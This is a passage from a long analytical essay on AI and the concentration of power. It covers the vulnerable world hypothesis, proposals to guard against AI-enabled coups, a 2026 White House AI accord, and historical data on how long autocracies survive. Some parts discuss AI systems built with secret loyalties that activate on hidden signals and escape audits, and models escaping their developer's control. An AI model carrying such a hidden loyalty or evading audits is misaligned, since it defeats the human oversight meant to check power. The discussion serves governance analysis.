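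Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders with equally good AI have the same chance of finding each one. Defenders repair every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers can expect to have nine they can use. At 50% they have 25, at 90% they have nine again, and at 99% they have about one. Better AI for everyone therefore makes this program more dangerous before it makes it safer. The eventual gain in safety depends on defenders installing repairs immediately, but many hospitals and power stations run software that nobody has updated for years.

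Biology probably looks worse for defenders, because a person can release a virus in a minute, while even a very fast vaccine programme takes months to protect a population. Private communication looks better for them, because a phone can encrypt a message instantly and no government can break good encryption by trying every key, although the police can still seize the phone or infect it with spyware. George Orwell argued in 1945 that cheap, simple weapons favour ordinary people and expensive ones favour despots. That rule is too general for AI, which is cheap to copy but expensive to run in large numbers.

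Diffusion could therefore protect people from censorship while exposing them to epidemics. Someone can support spreading language models widely without supporting the spread of the ability to design viruses.

### When anyone can destroy a city

Nick Bostrom considers the worst case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and humanity has not yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He thinks humanity has avoided this through luck, not good policy, since people cannot uninvent a technology.

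Bostrom's central example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Building a bomb turned out to require uranium or plutonium that only a large industrial effort could produce, but nobody could have been sure of that beforehand. Bostrom asks what would have happened if sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to cause a nuclear explosion. Governments could not have banned glass, metal and batteries, and sooner or later some of the people who wanted to destroy a city would have done it.

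A rough calculation shows why even very good policing would fail. If one person in ten million tried to destroy a city in a given year, a world of eight billion people would face 800 attempts. If police stopped 99% of them, eight cities would still be destroyed each year.

The hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing illegal acts, the world can't reliably solve its worst coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause destruction even if it badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting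 over a decade.

Bostrom recommends different protections against different black balls. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, he would recommend preventive policing so thorough that almost nobody could carry out a forbidden act. The remedy would be strong global governance if the danger came from states, for example because either of two powers could safely destroy the other by striking first. To show what the policing might involve, he describes a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck. AI interprets the recordings, and officers look at anything suspicious.

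Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or that anyone should introduce the tag now, and he acknowledges that such powers could make a global tyranny more likely. Critics think this understates the problem. In *Against Longtermism* (2021), the philosopher Émile Torres treats the surveillance proposal as an example of the extreme measures that fear for humanity's long-term future can seem to justify. The tag would make a mass refusal like the Romanian army's harder, because soldiers could no longer share doubts without the government hearing them.

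Caplan guesses that replacing today's many states with a single one would raise the chance of a lasting world tyranny from 0.1% to 25%. On those guesses, if tyranny and devastation are about equally bad, a world government is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of devastation by at least about 25 percentage points. In a world with easy nukes it would, because devastation would otherwise be nearly certain. But nobody knows whether such a technology is possible, and a government would have to build the surveillance before finding out, so people would bear the risk of tyranny even if the technology turned out to be impossible.

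If a weapon needs a rare ingredient, a government can control that ingredient and leave most people alone. It can guard uranium, or require companies that make synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. Bostrom chose glass, metal and electricity for his example so that controlling the ingredients would not work. Real weapons may fall between these cases, and AI could make them more like Bostrom's example by helping people substitute common materials for rare ones.

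### A strong state and a strong public

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty needs a state strong enough to enforce laws and provide services, and a public organised well enough to control it. They borrow Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, Leviathan. Under a Despotic Leviathan, as in China, the state overpowers society. Under an Absent Leviathan, society has no effective state, and people live with feuds or rigid customs. The Tiv of Nigeria, for example, accused ambitious people of witchcraft to keep anyone from becoming too powerful. This prevented tyranny, but it also prevented the Tiv from forming a state that could have protected them. A Shackled Leviathan, a strong state that the public controls, exists only in the corridor between these two conditions.

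Staying there requires both sides to keep growing stronger, which the book calls the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in place. When Athens strengthened its state, its citizens also gained new ways to restrain powerful men. Under the law of ostracism, they could vote once a year to banish one man for ten years.

Acemoglu and Robinson begin with a warning from the Epic of Gilgamesh. The people of Uruk complain that their king is a tyrant, so the gods create Enkidu, his equal in strength, to hold him in check. The two men fight, then become friends, and the city loses its protection. A check created from above can fail if the checker and the ruler would rather cooperate. The book's answer is a public that can act for itself, but AI might weaken that ability. The framework also has no independent measure of society's power. If we place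 a country in the corridor because it is free, the corridor can't explain why it is free.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier, applies the idea to AGI. A government that automates its agencies could watch and control people far more closely, and become despotic. If companies, criminals and private citizens got AGI while the government stayed slow, people might stop obeying or relying on the state, and it would become absent. Both could happen in the same country, for example if the army were automated while the courts were a decade behind. Bullock and his coauthors expect AGI to affect how individual officials make decisions, how agencies are structured and how voters influence policy. They recommend technical safeguards, agencies that combine AI with meaningful human oversight, and rules that can adapt. They also think keeping AI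 out of government is risky, because a state that can't keep up may lose its authority.

Dean Ball draws on the American founders to argue for a similar position in his launch essay for AI Futures, an OpenAI blog. He cites James Madison's warning that "parchment barriers", or written limits on power, won't restrain people who want more of it. He writes that the founders borrowed their imagery from Newton. They wanted ambition to check ambition, much as opposing forces keep planets in their orbits, and did not aim to spread power as widely as possible.

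Ball lists several principles and says they are in tension. People should keep their autonomy in using AI even when this costs some security or growth. A small class of serious risks needs collective action, which should be as narrow as possible. When an AI system does something that endangers bystanders or their property, someone must be able to trace the act to a responsible person or organisation, yet people should be free to use AI anonymously in many settings. The last two principles are the hardest to reconcile, because a system that can trace one dangerous act has to keep some record of many harmless ones.

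Ball works for one of the companies whose power a real balance would have to limit. The essay says less about what would make a leading company give up an advantage.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) would add AI itself to the balance. They treat certain advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, beside the people, the state and businesses, because these systems already shape information and decisions on a large scale. The term describes what the systems do and implies nothing about consciousness or legal personhood. They argue that if the law treats AI as a product, shifts in power may go unnoticed until after they have happened. Calling AI an actor risks letting its owner blame it, which Ball's rule about tracing acts to a responsible human would prevent.

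### Four safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the most concrete proposals in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They want developers to share their most capable systems with several independent parties, governments to set rules for their own use of AI, outsiders to audit the systems, and armed forces to buy from more than one supplier.

Sharing access is a remedy for a secret lead. If the legislature, the courts and outside auditors can use the same systems as the president's staff, they have a better chance of recognising a plan to evade them. They have to be independent, or they could become the president's allies, as Enkidu befriended Gilgamesh, the king he was created to oppose. Sharing with several institutions rather than with everyone also avoids most of Bostrom's problem, though each extra party is another place from which someone could steal the model.

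Rules on government use of AI would forbid, for example, systems that help officials spy on their political opponents or that obey illegal orders. Officials can ignore a law if nothing else stops them. A system trained to refuse would act more like General Xu, but officials could not replace it with a more willing colleague, as they did him, if every copy had the same training. Whoever controls the training could remove the refusal, though, so the rule needs someone else to check the system after each change.

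Audits are the only one of the four that could find a secret loyalty. The auditors would need access to the training data and the model's internal workings, and even then they could miss a loyalty that appears only after a hidden signal. They would also need to be free to report bad news. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned slightly more from Enron for consulting and other work than for the audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

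An army that buys from several suppliers is more likely to have some compromised machines, but much less likely to have most of them compromised. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of having built in a secret loyalty, independently of the others. An army that buys all its machines from one supplier has a 10% chance that all of them are compromised. If it buys equally from four, the chance that at least a quarter of its machines are compromised rises to 34%, but the chance that more than half are compromised falls to about 0.4%. The benefit shrinks if all four suppliers build on the same model. It disappears if the plotter is the commander-in-chief, since machines from every supplier would obey him.

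Rules and audits work only if someone enforces them. Dividing access and supply changes who can seize power, so it is closer to what Madison had in mind. It is also harder to achieve, because the people in the lead have to give something up.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to make sure they work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to receive their reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

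The accord therefore includes one of the four safeguards, outside audits, in a weak form. It doesn't require access for several parties or purchases from several suppliers, and it doesn't limit the government's own use of AI. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company. Gold and Talcott (2026) had already raised the question of enforcement on the day of the signing, in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*.

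The accord's wording matters more for the concentration of power. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* calls for controls to ensure that a company's technology "behaves as intended". That is a sensible test for a model that might hack a stranger's computer, but a model that secretly served the chief executive could also be behaving as he intended. The auditor would check whether the company controls its AI, while Davidson and colleagues worry about what a company or government would do with AI that it controls perfectly.

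The accord may still have some force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that voluntary commitments can come to define reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A court could then hold a careless developer to them. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly and set standards together, which could raise safety across the industry or help a few large firms coordinate against everyone else. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

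Most developments since then have been organisational. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead Super Intelligence Force. Clayton shares the leadership with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and senior officials from the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, all presidential appointees, and they have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) lists consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies among those the task force will consult. Clayton may let the industry set up its own regulatory body, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

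The commitments got their first deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the six companies. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Each also "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. This is progress because deadlines are more concrete than a statement of intentions, but the companies still choose their auditors, and the announced terms include no penalty for missing a date.

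Events at Nvidia in November raised doubts about the board committees. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive during a security scandal, as the board was reportedly preparing to remove him. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had personally lobbied the directors. The matter had nothing to do with model safety, and the directors may have had their own reasons for reinstating him. Still, a president who can influence a board's choice of chief executive might also influence how it responds to an audit.

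Binding rules would have to come from the states or Congress. Illinois already requires safety audits, and California has passed laws to validate AI auditors. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Democrats won both houses in November and have promised more oversight of AI companies, but in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

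Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. Outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Only that department could try to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. This divides power better than the accord does, because the company doesn't judge itself and no official alone can halt a rival's model. But the judge could act only against a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The judge could not stop a model for helping a president evade the courts if it stayed under its developer's control.

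## How long concentrated regimes have lasted, and what ended them

If the safeguards fail and someone takes control, the best guide to how long they might keep it is the record of earlier autocracies. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) documents the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people.

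### Rulers, regimes and unbroken autocracy

How long a dictatorship lasts depends on what one counts. Iran has been an autocracy for its entire independent history, but Geddes and colleagues count two regimes there since 1925. They define a regime as the set of rules, written or not, that determines who can belong to the small group making the most important decisions. A shah and then his son ruled Iran until 1979, when clerics seized power and arrested most of the old elite who were still in the country. A regime survives the loss of its leader if someone from the same group takes over, as Hosni Mubarak did after Islamists assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat.

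The median autocratic regime lasted 14 years. The median was eight years for military regimes, in which officers rule together and can restrain their leader, and for personalist regimes, in which one man controls policy and appointments. Autocracy lasted longer than individual regimes because a new dictatorship often replaced the old one. The median unbroken period without democracy was 23 years in one dataset and 28 in another. The table converts these medians into annual hazards, assuming for simplicity that the hazard is constant.

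| Measure | Median length | Annual hazard | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military or personalist regime | 8 years | 8.3% | 0.02% |
| Any autocratic regime | 14 years | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Unbroken autocracy under any regime | 23 or 28 years | 3.0% or 2.4% | 5% or 8% |

Individual leaders held power for less time than their regimes did. On average, a leader ruled for about seven years before being ousted, and the regime survived his removal about half the time. When a regime did break down, another autocracy replaced it more than half the time, so fewer than a quarter of all leadership changes led to democracy.

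Bolivia had three regimes between 1964 and 1979, each led by a current or former military officer. Each fall was a disaster for the group that lost power but made little difference to Bolivians who wanted democracy. Concentrated power can therefore last much longer than any particular ruler's plans. A series of dictators with different goals is still less dangerous than one regime that keeps the same goals, because any of those dictators might give up power.

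### Parties, revolutions and age

Regimes with a ruling party tend to last longer than those that depend on one man or on the army. Magaloni's *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* builds on Barbara Geddes's work on this pattern and adds that regular multiparty elections can give the ruling party more bargaining power over the dictator. He can't easily discard a party that he needs at the next election, so its members have more reason to believe his promises. Parties also make leaders easier to replace. In party regimes, rivals oust the leader more than twice as often as the regime fails.

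Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that regimes that begin in violent revolution are especially durable. Revolutionaries attack powerful groups at home and abroad, and those groups fight back. If the new regime survives the resulting war, it has a united leadership and an army that its own party built, and it has usually destroyed the churches, landowners and old officer corps that might have organised against it. Many revolutionary governments lose that war, so a would-be dictator could not count on this method. A loyal automated army would give him some of the same advantages without a war.

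To stay in power forever, a ruler needs his regime's risk of ending to keep falling as it ages. Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) found that the lifetimes of ancient empires fitted a constant risk of collapse, so an old empire was about as likely to fall in the next century as a young one. *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (2023), by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, found that premodern states became more likely to end as they aged, until the risk levelled off. Neither pattern resembles MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", in which each period in power makes the next one safer.

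### How rulers lose power

Svolik's count, in which insiders carried out more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional removals of dictators, includes rulers at every stage. Long-serving rulers face different dangers. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) covers the 181 leaders who ran autocracies other than monarchies between 1992 and 2019. Among those who had ruled for at least twenty years, 31% died in office, revolts removed 24%, and coups removed only 10%. Among personalist leaders who had ruled that long, 40% died in office, as did 50% of those aged 65 or over.

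Leaders who were at least 65 and had ruled for twenty years ended up ruling for a median of 30 years. Leaders can also change the rules that would make them leave. Thirteen authoritarian leaders extended their term limits between 1992 and 2009, and twelve of them then ruled for at least another decade or died in office. A revolt ousted the thirteenth, Tunisia's Ben Ali, seven years after his extension.

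Svolik argues that a dictator who lasts has usually become an established autocrat, whose allies can no longer threaten him. That is probably true of many of them, but part of the fall in average risk over time could appear even if no ruler ever became safer. Suppose half of all dictators face a 10% risk of losing power each year, the other half face 2%, and these risks never change. The average risk starts at 6%. After thirty years, only 4% of the weaker rulers are still in office, compared with 55% of the stronger ones, so the average risk among the survivors has dropped to 2.6%. Someone who looked only at the averages would think that time in office had made the survivors safer.

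Coups against long-serving rulers are rare, but the people around a ruler still affect whether he keeps power. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that where leaders died in office, the elite had agreed about using repression. When mass protests bring a ruler down, it is usually because soldiers or police refused to protect him or removed him. A ruler whose guards were machines might therefore have survived many of the revolts as well as the coups, so the 10% figure for coups understates how much he would gain from such guards.

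Mass protest had already become less effective before anyone had such guards. Erica Chenoweth, who keeps a record of mass campaigns against governments, reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that peaceful campaigns still succeeded more often than armed ones, but that both had become less successful over the previous decade. Chenoweth suggested that recent movements were smaller, relied too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes and other forms of noncooperation, and faced governments that had learned from earlier uprisings. Those governments still relied mostly on ordinary police and soldiers, so AI would strengthen a trend that already favours them.

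Economic trouble also brings regimes down. *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes, 1999) reviewed two decades of research and found strong evidence that regime changes of all kinds are more likely in a downturn. A study by Adam Przeworski and others had concluded that economic crises don't destabilise dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues reply that it measured only whether countries became democratic, so it would not have counted a case in which a recession led one general to overthrow another's regime. A government that drew its income from automated industry might avoid some of these crises, though it would still have to manage the economy competently.

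Most dictators do not leave peacefully. Force contributed to the end of more than 80% of the personalist regimes that fell and more than 60% of the party regimes. Military regimes more often ended through elections or a change of rules. Officers can return to their barracks, while personal rulers often have nowhere safe to go. After losing power, 69% of personalist leaders faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of party leaders. Leaders who expect such a fate have a strong reason to keep fighting. Fewer than one in five regimes that ended by force were followed by democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended without it. Geddes and colleagues caution that countries where regimes fall violently may differ in other ways that make democracy harder.

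Foreign powers have removed few dictators since the Cold War, but they have kept some in place. When Geddes and colleagues published their data in 2014, they called the fate of Syria's dictatorship undecided. Bashar al-Assad stayed in power for another ten years with Russian and Iranian help. In November 2024, while his allies were busy elsewhere, rebels began an offensive and took Damascus in less than two weeks.

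### When the ruler dies

Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* reports their results. It was written after the death of Uzbekistan's president Islam Karimov, whose prime minister took over without a struggle, although the constitution gave the job to the chairman of the Senate.

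| Outcome | Leader died in office | Leader left another way |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the change | 6% | 32% |

A leader's death is more dangerous to a regime than this comparison suggests, because the right-hand column includes coups and revolts, which happen because a regime is already in trouble. An ordinary year is a better comparison. The typical regime in the 1946–2010 data had about a 5% chance of ending in an ordinary year, and a 13% chance in the year around a leader's death. The risk then fell to an average of about 3% a year over the next four years.

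When a ruler dies in office, the elite have strong reasons to stay united. They supported him until his death, and they could all lose their positions in a fight over the succession. But highly personalised regimes, which depend on one man, collapsed after 22% of leaders' deaths, compared with 6% for regimes with a strong party or another established institution. Guinea had a ruling party and regular elections under Sékou Touré, but neither had much power independent of him. When he died during heart surgery in 1984, the army seized power before anyone had settled the succession, then disbanded his party and abolished the constitution.

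Assassinations may have larger effects than natural deaths. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compared successful and failed assassination attempts on world leaders between 1875 and 2004. Attempts are more common in troubled countries, but once someone has fired, luck largely determines whether the leader dies, so the countries where he survived are a good comparison for those where he didn't. On average, killing an autocrat led to a lasting move towards democracy. Elites often have time to prepare for a natural death, but not for an assassination. If a ruler had arranged for an AI system to succeed him immediately, killing him would not have this effect.

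Naming a human heir is risky. Most autocrats avoid it because the heir can build his own following and remove them early. Mubarak's plan to hand Egypt to his son helped turn the elite against him, and the army ousted Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe when he seemed to be preparing his wife to succeed him. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan gave up the presidency to a chosen successor in 2019 but kept control behind the scenes. That successor forced him out and arrested his intelligence chief during the protests of January 2022.

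European monarchies partly solved the problem of succession through primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits the throne. In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell found that monarchs were safer under this rule than in states that elected the king or passed the crown to a brother. A young son can wait for his father to die, but a brother close to the king's age may never get his turn. The nobles also knew in advance whom to support. But nobody could choose the eldest son's abilities or opinions, so primogeniture kept the family in power without guaranteeing that its goals would stay the same.

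If dictators didn't age, the average one would rule for about four years longer than the current 12 or so, according to an estimate by Anders Sandberg that Finnveden and colleagues cite. Sandberg explained his method in an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. He applied a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard statistical method for estimating how much a factor such as age raises or lowers the risk of an event, to databases of political leaders. He then calculated how long the leaders would rule if they didn't age. In his account, a new dictator is in great danger, becomes safer as he gets rid of his rivals, and slowly becomes more vulnerable again, partly because of age. Most dictators lose power to people around them long before old age matters.

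If a ruler's yearly risk of losing power is constant, an average of 12 years in power implies a risk of about 8% and an average of 16 years implies about 6%. Ageing would then account for only a quarter of the risk. But it matters much more for the exceptional dictators behind the worry about permanent rule, since half of the oldest and longest-serving personal rulers die in office. If such a ruler has a 6% chance of losing power each year and half of that comes from natural death, ending ageing would double his expected remaining time in power from about 17 years to 33, but he would still have less than a 5% chance of lasting another century.

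Caplan thinks there is an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had become immortal. That implies about a 0.3% risk of losing power each year from his actual death in 1953 to the interview in 2018. At the 6% annual risk implied by Sandberg's average, his chance of still ruling would be under 2%. Stalin was plainly safer than the average dictator by the end of his life, so the true chance is probably between these two estimates, but too few past leaders were like him to say where.

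According to Nyrup, the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Longer lives could explain the rise, but so could better methods of holding on to power. Only the second explanation would suggest that dangers to dictators other than natural death were shrinking too.

### Germany, the Soviet Union, China and North Korea

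Foreign armies ended Nazi Germany after twelve years. The most serious attempt to overthrow the regime from inside came in July 1944, when Claus von Stauffenberg, an army officer, set off a bomb at Hitler's headquarters. Hitler survived, and the plot collapsed within a day as other commanders learned he was alive. Most of the army kept obeying until the Allies had overrun the country. Germany is hard to reconcile with Caplan's view that totalitarian regimes were short-lived mostly by accident, because conquest was central to what Hitler wanted. A regime with his goals would probably have kept starting wars until it lost one. A more cautious German dictator might have lasted as long as Francisco Franco, who kept Spain out of the war and ruled until he died in 1975.

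The Soviet Union became less repressive after Stalin died and fell apart when a later leader tried to reform it, 74 years after the revolution. Party insiders removed two of its eight leaders, Georgy Malenkov and Nikita Khrushchev, while the two who ruled longest, Stalin and Leonid Brezhnev, died in office. The regime survived Brezhnev's death in 1982 and those of his two elderly successors by 1985, but these deaths led the party to choose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. He allowed contested elections and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. In August 1991 hard-liners detained him and sent tanks into Moscow. Special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, the coup failed within three days, and the Soviet Union dissolved by the end of the year. Gorbachev's reforms had divided the people who controlled the army, and when some of them tried to reverse those reforms, too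 few soldiers would help.

China shows that a totalitarian regime can soften while the autocracy survives. Mao died in September 1976. Within a month his successor, Hua Guofeng, had the leadership's guards arrest Mao's widow and her closest allies, who wanted to continue Mao's radical policies. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had twice purged, became the dominant leader by the end of 1978. He gave people much more freedom in their work and private lives, but he kept the party's monopoly on power and sent the army against demonstrators in 1989. The change came from a leader's death and his successors' choices, and the regime survived because the party kept control of the army throughout. Later leaders could tighten control again. In 2018 China's legislature abolished the presidency's two-term limit, which dated from Deng's reforms.

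North Korea has come closest to handing down totalitarian rule unchanged. Of the sixteen countries with communist governments in 1988, five soon ceased to exist, five became democracies, Afghanistan fell to warlords, and five, including North Korea, kept the old regime. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has handed power from father to son twice. Kim Jong Il had been the acknowledged heir for more than a decade when his father died in 1994, and the regime then survived a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people. His son, Kim Jong Un, had only a few years' preparation before taking over in 2011, and two years later he had his powerful uncle executed. Closed borders and harsh punishment for whole families help explain why no revolt succeeded. China also helped the regime survive. Its army saved North Korea from defeat in 1950, and it has supplied the country with food and fuel.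 North Korea now also has nuclear weapons to deter an invasion.

North Korea's survival is weaker evidence for permanence than it seems. 80,000 Hours put the dynasty's age at 76 years. If 280 regimes each had the typical 4.8% chance of falling each year, and enough time to reach that age, about six or seven would be expected to reach it by luck. The Kims have probably been better at staying in power than most dictators, but one family's survival can't show that their annual risk of falling is close to zero, because even a regime with a 3.9% risk would have a 5% chance of lasting 76 years.

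### No case of the feared kind

None of these regimes ruled the world, and all of them needed human soldiers, police and officials, so history has no example of the kind of regime that people fear AI could make possible. People draw opposite conclusions from this.

Sceptics argue that permanent concentrated power has no precedent. Many dictators have wanted to rule indefinitely, and some had enormous armies, secret police and decades in which to try. 80,000 Hours notes that no totalitarian state has come close to dominating the world, and none has kept an oppressive regime unchanged for more than about a century. A million years of such rule would be about ten thousand times longer than any on record. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism over about the next century at under 1%.

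Finnveden and colleagues argue that a world government run by loyal AI could lack the weaknesses that brought down earlier regimes, so the collapse of those regimes is not strong evidence that this one would fail. For example, Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century, but a world government would have no outsiders to invade it. Finnveden and colleagues add that governing the whole world was impossible until quite recently, so the fact that nobody has done it is weak evidence about the future.

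Both conclusions are partly right, because past hazard rates would be a poor guide only after a regime had disarmed its rivals and replaced its human staff. At the 8.3% annual hazard of past military and personalist regimes, a ruler would have about a 35% chance of losing power before finishing this if it took five years, and about an 82% chance if it took twenty.

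## Whether rulers have shared power when they needed people

A regime that replaced its human staff might be hard to remove, but it would not necessarily treat people badly. The argument that it would treat them badly depends on premise 1 of the case for rule by a few, that historically rulers shared power mainly because they needed large numbers of people. The warnings about an intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment depend on much the same claim.

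If the claim is right, people should have gained power where rulers came to need them more, and lost it or never had it where rulers could manage without them. The forecast about AI depends mostly on the second case, which has fewer historical examples.

### Weapons and armies

Ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that expensive weapons favour despots and cheap ones favour ordinary people. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. People could make a musket almost anywhere, and he thought this had made the American and French revolutions possible. Only three or four countries could build an atomic bomb, so he expected two or three super-states to divide the world, unable to conquer one another and safe from revolt at home.

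Orwell allowed for exceptions, and there have been large ones. Britain and France have had nuclear weapons for more than sixty years and are still democracies, and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it fell apart. A ruler can't use an atomic bomb against a crowd in his own capital. The price of a weapon probably matters less to his subjects than whether he can use it against them and how many people he needs to operate it.

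Railways made ordinary men much more useful to governments. Before them, an army had to live largely off the land it crossed, and an army of millions would have starved. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, using 443 country-years of war. They compared each country with itself before and after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war. After that date, wartime armies were about 2 million men larger, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher, compared with an eighteenth-century average of 1.6%. The share fell back by about two points after 1970, when accurate guided missiles became practical. There was no comparable jump after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass citizen army.

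Governments that expected a war might have built more railways to prepare for it, which would make the effect of railways look larger than it was. Onorato and colleagues answer that private companies owned most of the track, and that governments that nationalised their railways later built less. Their evidence about missiles is weaker, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970.

This explains the size of armies, but soldiers do not automatically get rights. Onorato and colleagues also date universal conscription, meaning a draft with no exemption for property owners and no option to pay for a substitute. The table lists their dates beside the year each country gave the vote to all or nearly all adult men.

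| Country | Universal conscription | Vote for nearly all men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1916 | 1918 | 2 years |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 | 5 years |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 | 39 years |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917, briefly | 43 years |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 | 52 years |
| France | 1905, after a brief episode in 1793–94 | 1848 | The vote came 57 years earlier |
| China | 1953 | No free national elections since | None so far |

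Britain and Italy explicitly tied the vote to military service. Britain's 1918 law let men who had served in the war vote at 19 instead of 21, and Italy's 1912 law gave the vote at 21 to men who could read or had done military service, and at 30 to other men. But Austria, Russia and Japan drafted men for decades without giving them a say in government. Democracy may also help states raise larger armies. In the army study, great powers had about 1.3 percentage points more of their population in the military when they were democracies, perhaps because voters are more willing to fight for a government they chose.

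The end of the mass army is a better test of what AI might do, because it left governments needing far fewer soldiers. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from them. From 1974, dozens of other countries became democracies, starting with Portugal, where junior officers overthrew the dictatorship. This shows that men could keep their rights after rulers stopped needing them as soldiers, but it doesn't refute the premise, because governments still needed workers and taxpayers.

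The best evidence on what happens when a ruler can put down a revolt with fewer people is less reassuring. For *Jumping the Gun* (2023), Hariri and Wingender collected data on the spread of 29 military technologies useful for repression, including the machine gun and the combat helicopter, covering every independent country between 1820 and 2010. The weapons spread from Western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did, and autocracies that had them were less likely to become democratic. In the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*, Wingender argues that a regime gets stronger "the more protesters a regime can kill using as few resources as possible". Hariri and Wingender also told Scientia, in *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development*, that a ruler who imports weapons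 has less reason to offer representation in return for taxes or conscription.

Secure autocrats may buy more weapons, in which case the weapons would be a result of their security. Hariri and Wingender therefore predicted each country's arsenal from the weapons other countries had adopted, giving nearby countries more weight, and used the prediction in place of the actual arsenal. This works if foreign arsenals affect a country's politics only through that country's own arsenal.

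Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, repeated the analysis with less weight on older weapons, and then leaving out one country, decade or region at a time. The main result hardly changed. They were less sure about the assumption behind the prediction. When they shuffled the predicted arsenals among countries 1,000 times, only one shuffle produced a link with income per head as strong as the real one. The real link is therefore unlikely to be chance, and countries near well-armed neighbours may differ in wealth as well as weapons.

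The list of repressive technologies also includes the breech-loading rifle, which Orwell thought had let small nations fight for their independence because it was cheap and easy to smuggle. Both views can be right, because the rifle helped rebels who could get it as well as governments whose subjects were still using older guns.

### Crops, canals and officials

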